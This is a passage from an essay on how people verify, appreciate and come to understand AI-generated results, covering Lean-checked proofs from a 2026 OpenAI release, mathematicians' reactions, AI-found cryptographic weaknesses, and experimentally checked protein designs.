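Twenty lines are manageable when the whole field is paying attention, but on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which would be about 156 problems. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

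A formal statement is easier to confirm when it is short and uses definitions already in Mathlib. One of the most important results in the release has a nine-line formal statement that uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for cheating. A problem about newer or more specialised objects may need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. Whoever formalises it must write them, and each new definition is another place where a slip like the one about twin primes can go unnoticed.

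Experts notice when such work is bad. In May 2026, Meta published what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that they were full of errors. Experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. That proof took a large team of AI agents 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. The time needed to write formal proofs is therefore falling quickly. Reading the statements may become the slowest part, although AI systems can help with that too.

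Without a Lean proof, people must judge the argument itself. One of OpenAI's results concerns whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. By the time they wrote, 3 proofs from the release had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. These are cases of correction, but both readers and OpenAI's own models may have helped find the faults.

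### What people did after the proofs arrived

A Lean proof shows that people have verified a result, but one has to look at what they did next to find out whether they understand it.

The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard for computers to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. One of OpenAI's papers proves the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to assemble some of the main claims from passages scattered throughout it. The proof relies on a new mathematical code that she described as "some alien craziness".

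Moshkovitz is about as well prepared to understand this proof as anyone could be, but at first she had very little appreciation of it. She suspected there might be another proof, based on a more natural code. If she or anyone else finds it, that would be good evidence of reproduction, because a person would have reached the result by a route the AI hadn't shown them.

Other mathematicians recognised parts of the proofs immediately. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as different as they could be. He could appreciate what the AI had done because the idea was his, but he was stunned by where the AI had used it. The chess grandmasters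 similarly knew the ingredients of AlphaZero's plans but not when to use them.

The best-understood case is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, also from the October release. The full hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, while the new result shows that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. They had expected it to need new concepts, but it connected ideas they already knew. Alexander Dunn, who had developed some of its techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

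People did more than admire the result. They worked out what the 199-page proof was made of and which parts were familiar. But this is still appreciation, because they did it after seeing the answer. Few of them had expected such a proof to exist. Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

They also report that a follow-up paper appeared quickly. A follow-up doesn't by itself show deeper understanding, because a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. For example, someone who has never read the proof can build on the statement that no zero has a real part above 7/8. A follow-up is better evidence of understanding when it adapts the method, for example to replace 7/8 with a smaller number.

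Some mathematicians believe that people could have found certain AI results themselves. A reader's comment on a post by Marcus quotes Melanie Matchett Wood on a counterexample found by ChatGPT. She believed that the experts who analysed it would have found one if they had come together a month earlier and spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent on the analysis. She was one of the people who studied the solution closely, so she may be right. But people easily underestimate how hard a problem was once they have seen the answer, and those experts already knew that a counterexample existed. A fair test would give a similar group a problem that an AI had solved, before the solution became public, without telling them whether the answer was yes or no.

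### Results that experts did not expect

Several of the year's results surprised experts. One was a faster algorithm for multiplying two very long numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits, and the best method previously known took roughly *n* log *n*. OpenAI's algorithm takes slightly fewer, which Aaronson describes as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. He gives the new running time as *n* times log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate.

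For numbers with a billion digits, the new method would save about three steps in every ten trillion, even if it had no overhead. Nobody could detect this difference by timing the two methods on a computer. The evidence that the new method is faster has to come from a proof, and people who don't follow the proof have no other evidence to judge by.

On 26 October, OpenAI released three more results. One disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. The hypothesis states that, in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the formula. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. OpenAI's disproof has been checked in Lean.

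The experts would probably have rejected these results if they had judged them by how plausible they seemed. Surprise is a poor sign of error in mathematics for the same reason as in chess. Unlike chess players, mathematicians had a reliable way to check the results, so their mistaken expectations did no harm.

OpenAI has also changed how it releases results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For the exponential time hypothesis, it recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose it, and Ryan Williams, who had worked on related questions for years.

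Another of the October results was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can concentrate strongly for an instant, but the conjecture says they are much less concentrated at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

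杨 identifies a new auxiliary equation as the key to the proof. Knowing that is a first step towards appreciating the proof, because readers then know where to look. Mathematicians would show more understanding if they could explain why the equation works, shorten the proof, or use a similar equation on a different problem. Verifying the proof in Lean took a day, but people had to form groups to start understanding it.

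The third result, in physics, is harder to verify. It concerns the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. 杨 mentions Lean proofs for the other two results but says that experts, including Nobel laureates, were reviewing this one. They have to judge whether a long argument by a very capable author is right, as mathematicians did before Lean.

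### Is understanding the point?

Many mathematicians are unhappy with a future in which AI systems prove theorems and people merely confirm them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

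The medallists argue that a famous problem used to be useful because nobody could solve it without a new idea. After someone did, other mathematicians discussed and simplified the solution for years, until it was clear enough for a textbook. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had improved. It is weaker evidence now that an AI system can produce one without anyone learning the idea behind it. They fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers will use up good problems, including those that students learn from, and that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics.

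Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. For instance, people use the classification of finite simple groups even though no individual can absorb all of it. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and sees verified machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians.

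Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, takes a position between the two. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means of doing so, while others mainly want to understand, and solve problems for that purpose. He thinks neither attitude is wrong. But he agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing down cubes and taking the differences between them, then the differences between those. The attempt failed, but it helped him understand such sequences much better when he later studied them at school.

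Nguyen is right that people can safely use a theorem they don't understand if its statement is correct and the theorem is all they need. This is the clearest case in which overseers need to understand very little of a superhuman system's output. Rejecting a proof in Lean does almost no harm, because the problem just stays open, and a theorem whose proof Lean accepts stays true when circumstances change.

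The medallists' concern matters in practice when people want to do something the theorem doesn't cover. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for all sorts of new things. They could also ask an AI system to do this, but they would then need another check on its output. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs much more than digesting them, which Tao describes as "subjective and human-paced".

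### From a theorem to a decision about security

Cryptography shows why a correct result may not be enough. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for official approval, and no live system relied on it.

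HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review, according to Qtonic Quantum. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, but they had had weeks to examine the mathematics because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. People made this correction because of an AI result. They had failed to find the weakness themselves, but once Claude pointed it out, they could confirm that it was real and knew what to do.

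HAWK belongs to a family of methods that rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Users of the other methods needed to know whether the same weakness affected them, and they couldn't tell just from knowing that the attack on HAWK was correct. Qtonic Quantum reports that, according to the researcher who posted the attack, it doesn't affect Falcon, ML-DSA or other lattice methods.

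Claude also found a new attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the reduced form has fewer rounds than real systems use.

Someone could confirm that this attack works and still be unable to tell a bank whether its messages are safe. Their safety depends on whether anyone can extend the attack to the full number of rounds with resources a real attacker could have. Anthropic says that neither attack currently affects any system in use.

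Judging where a result applies takes more than verification. People have to know what an attack relies on and whether other systems share it. This is similar to judging the altered cases that test appreciation. Whether someone will find a stronger attack on AES depends on future research, and there is no proof to check.

### When an experiment does the checking

In laboratory science, experiments can check an AI's output. For example, AI models can design new proteins, often to bind to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. A laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds, without anyone knowing why the model chose that design.

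That success rate can be very useful in a laboratory, though it would be far too low for the insulin system on the hospital ward. If each design independently had a 10% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 29 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. The failed designs would use up some time and materials.

A test of whether experts can predict which designs will fail would have to measure how well they distinguish successes from failures, because an expert who predicted that every design would fail would be right 90% of the time but useless. The table shows how much different levels of skill would help with 1,000 designs, of which 100 bind.

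| What the expert rejects | Designs left to test | Share of these that bind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% |
| Half of all designs, at random | 500 | 10% |
| Half of the failures and a tenth of the successes | 540 | 17% |
| Nine-tenths of the failures and a tenth of the successes | 180 | 50% |

Even the moderate skill in the third row would save almost half of the laboratory work. But experts may find it hard to reach that level, especially if a program has already removed the most obvious failures. The experts in *SciPredict* did have some success at recognising which experimental questions a language model could answer, so it would be worth asking protein designers to rate each design before the results arrive.

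If experts turned out to be no better than chance, the laboratory could carry on as before and still find the proteins that bind, because its experiments catch the errors. But it would learn only about the designs it tested, and nobody could say why some of them failed or which kind of target the model will do poorly on next.

An experiment can also answer the wrong question, much like the flawed statement about twin primes. A protein that binds to its target in a test tube may break down in the body, fail to reach the right organ or cause harm. Researchers who want a medicine also need animal studies and clinical trials, which take years and are much more expensive than a binding test. They can therefore check fewer designs with the experiments that come closest to what they want to know.

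### Decisions without a quick answer

Many important decisions have neither kind of check. Suppose a government asks a superhuman system how fast to replace its encryption with methods that resist quantum computers, and the system recommends an eight-year plan.

Lean could confirm the theorems that the plan relies on, but not that the plan is good, because nobody can write a precise definition of "good" that everyone accepts. Replacing the encryption quickly costs more and may introduce mistakes, while doing it slowly leaves data at risk for longer. People who weigh these drawbacks differently would need different definitions, and a proof that the plan meets one definition wouldn't satisfy those who prefer another.

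An experiment wouldn't settle it either. The government would learn whether eight years was too slow only if a serious attack came during that time. If none came, the plan might have been right, or the government might just have been lucky. A laboratory can test hundreds of proteins side by side, but there is only one government and one future to observe. By the time the outcome is clear, officials may also have replaced the system that gave the advice, so they would learn little about whether to trust its successor.

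The laboratory can also tolerate failures, but the government can't, because someone who records encrypted messages today can read them years later if a good enough attack appears. Changing the encryption then would protect new messages, but not the ones already copied.

Officials can still check parts of the plan by testing the replacement software, trying it in one department first and asking cryptographers which systems are most exposed. These checks would catch some errors early, including ones nobody had anticipated. But people have to rely on their own judgement or the system's to decide whether the plan as a whole is better than a faster or slower one.
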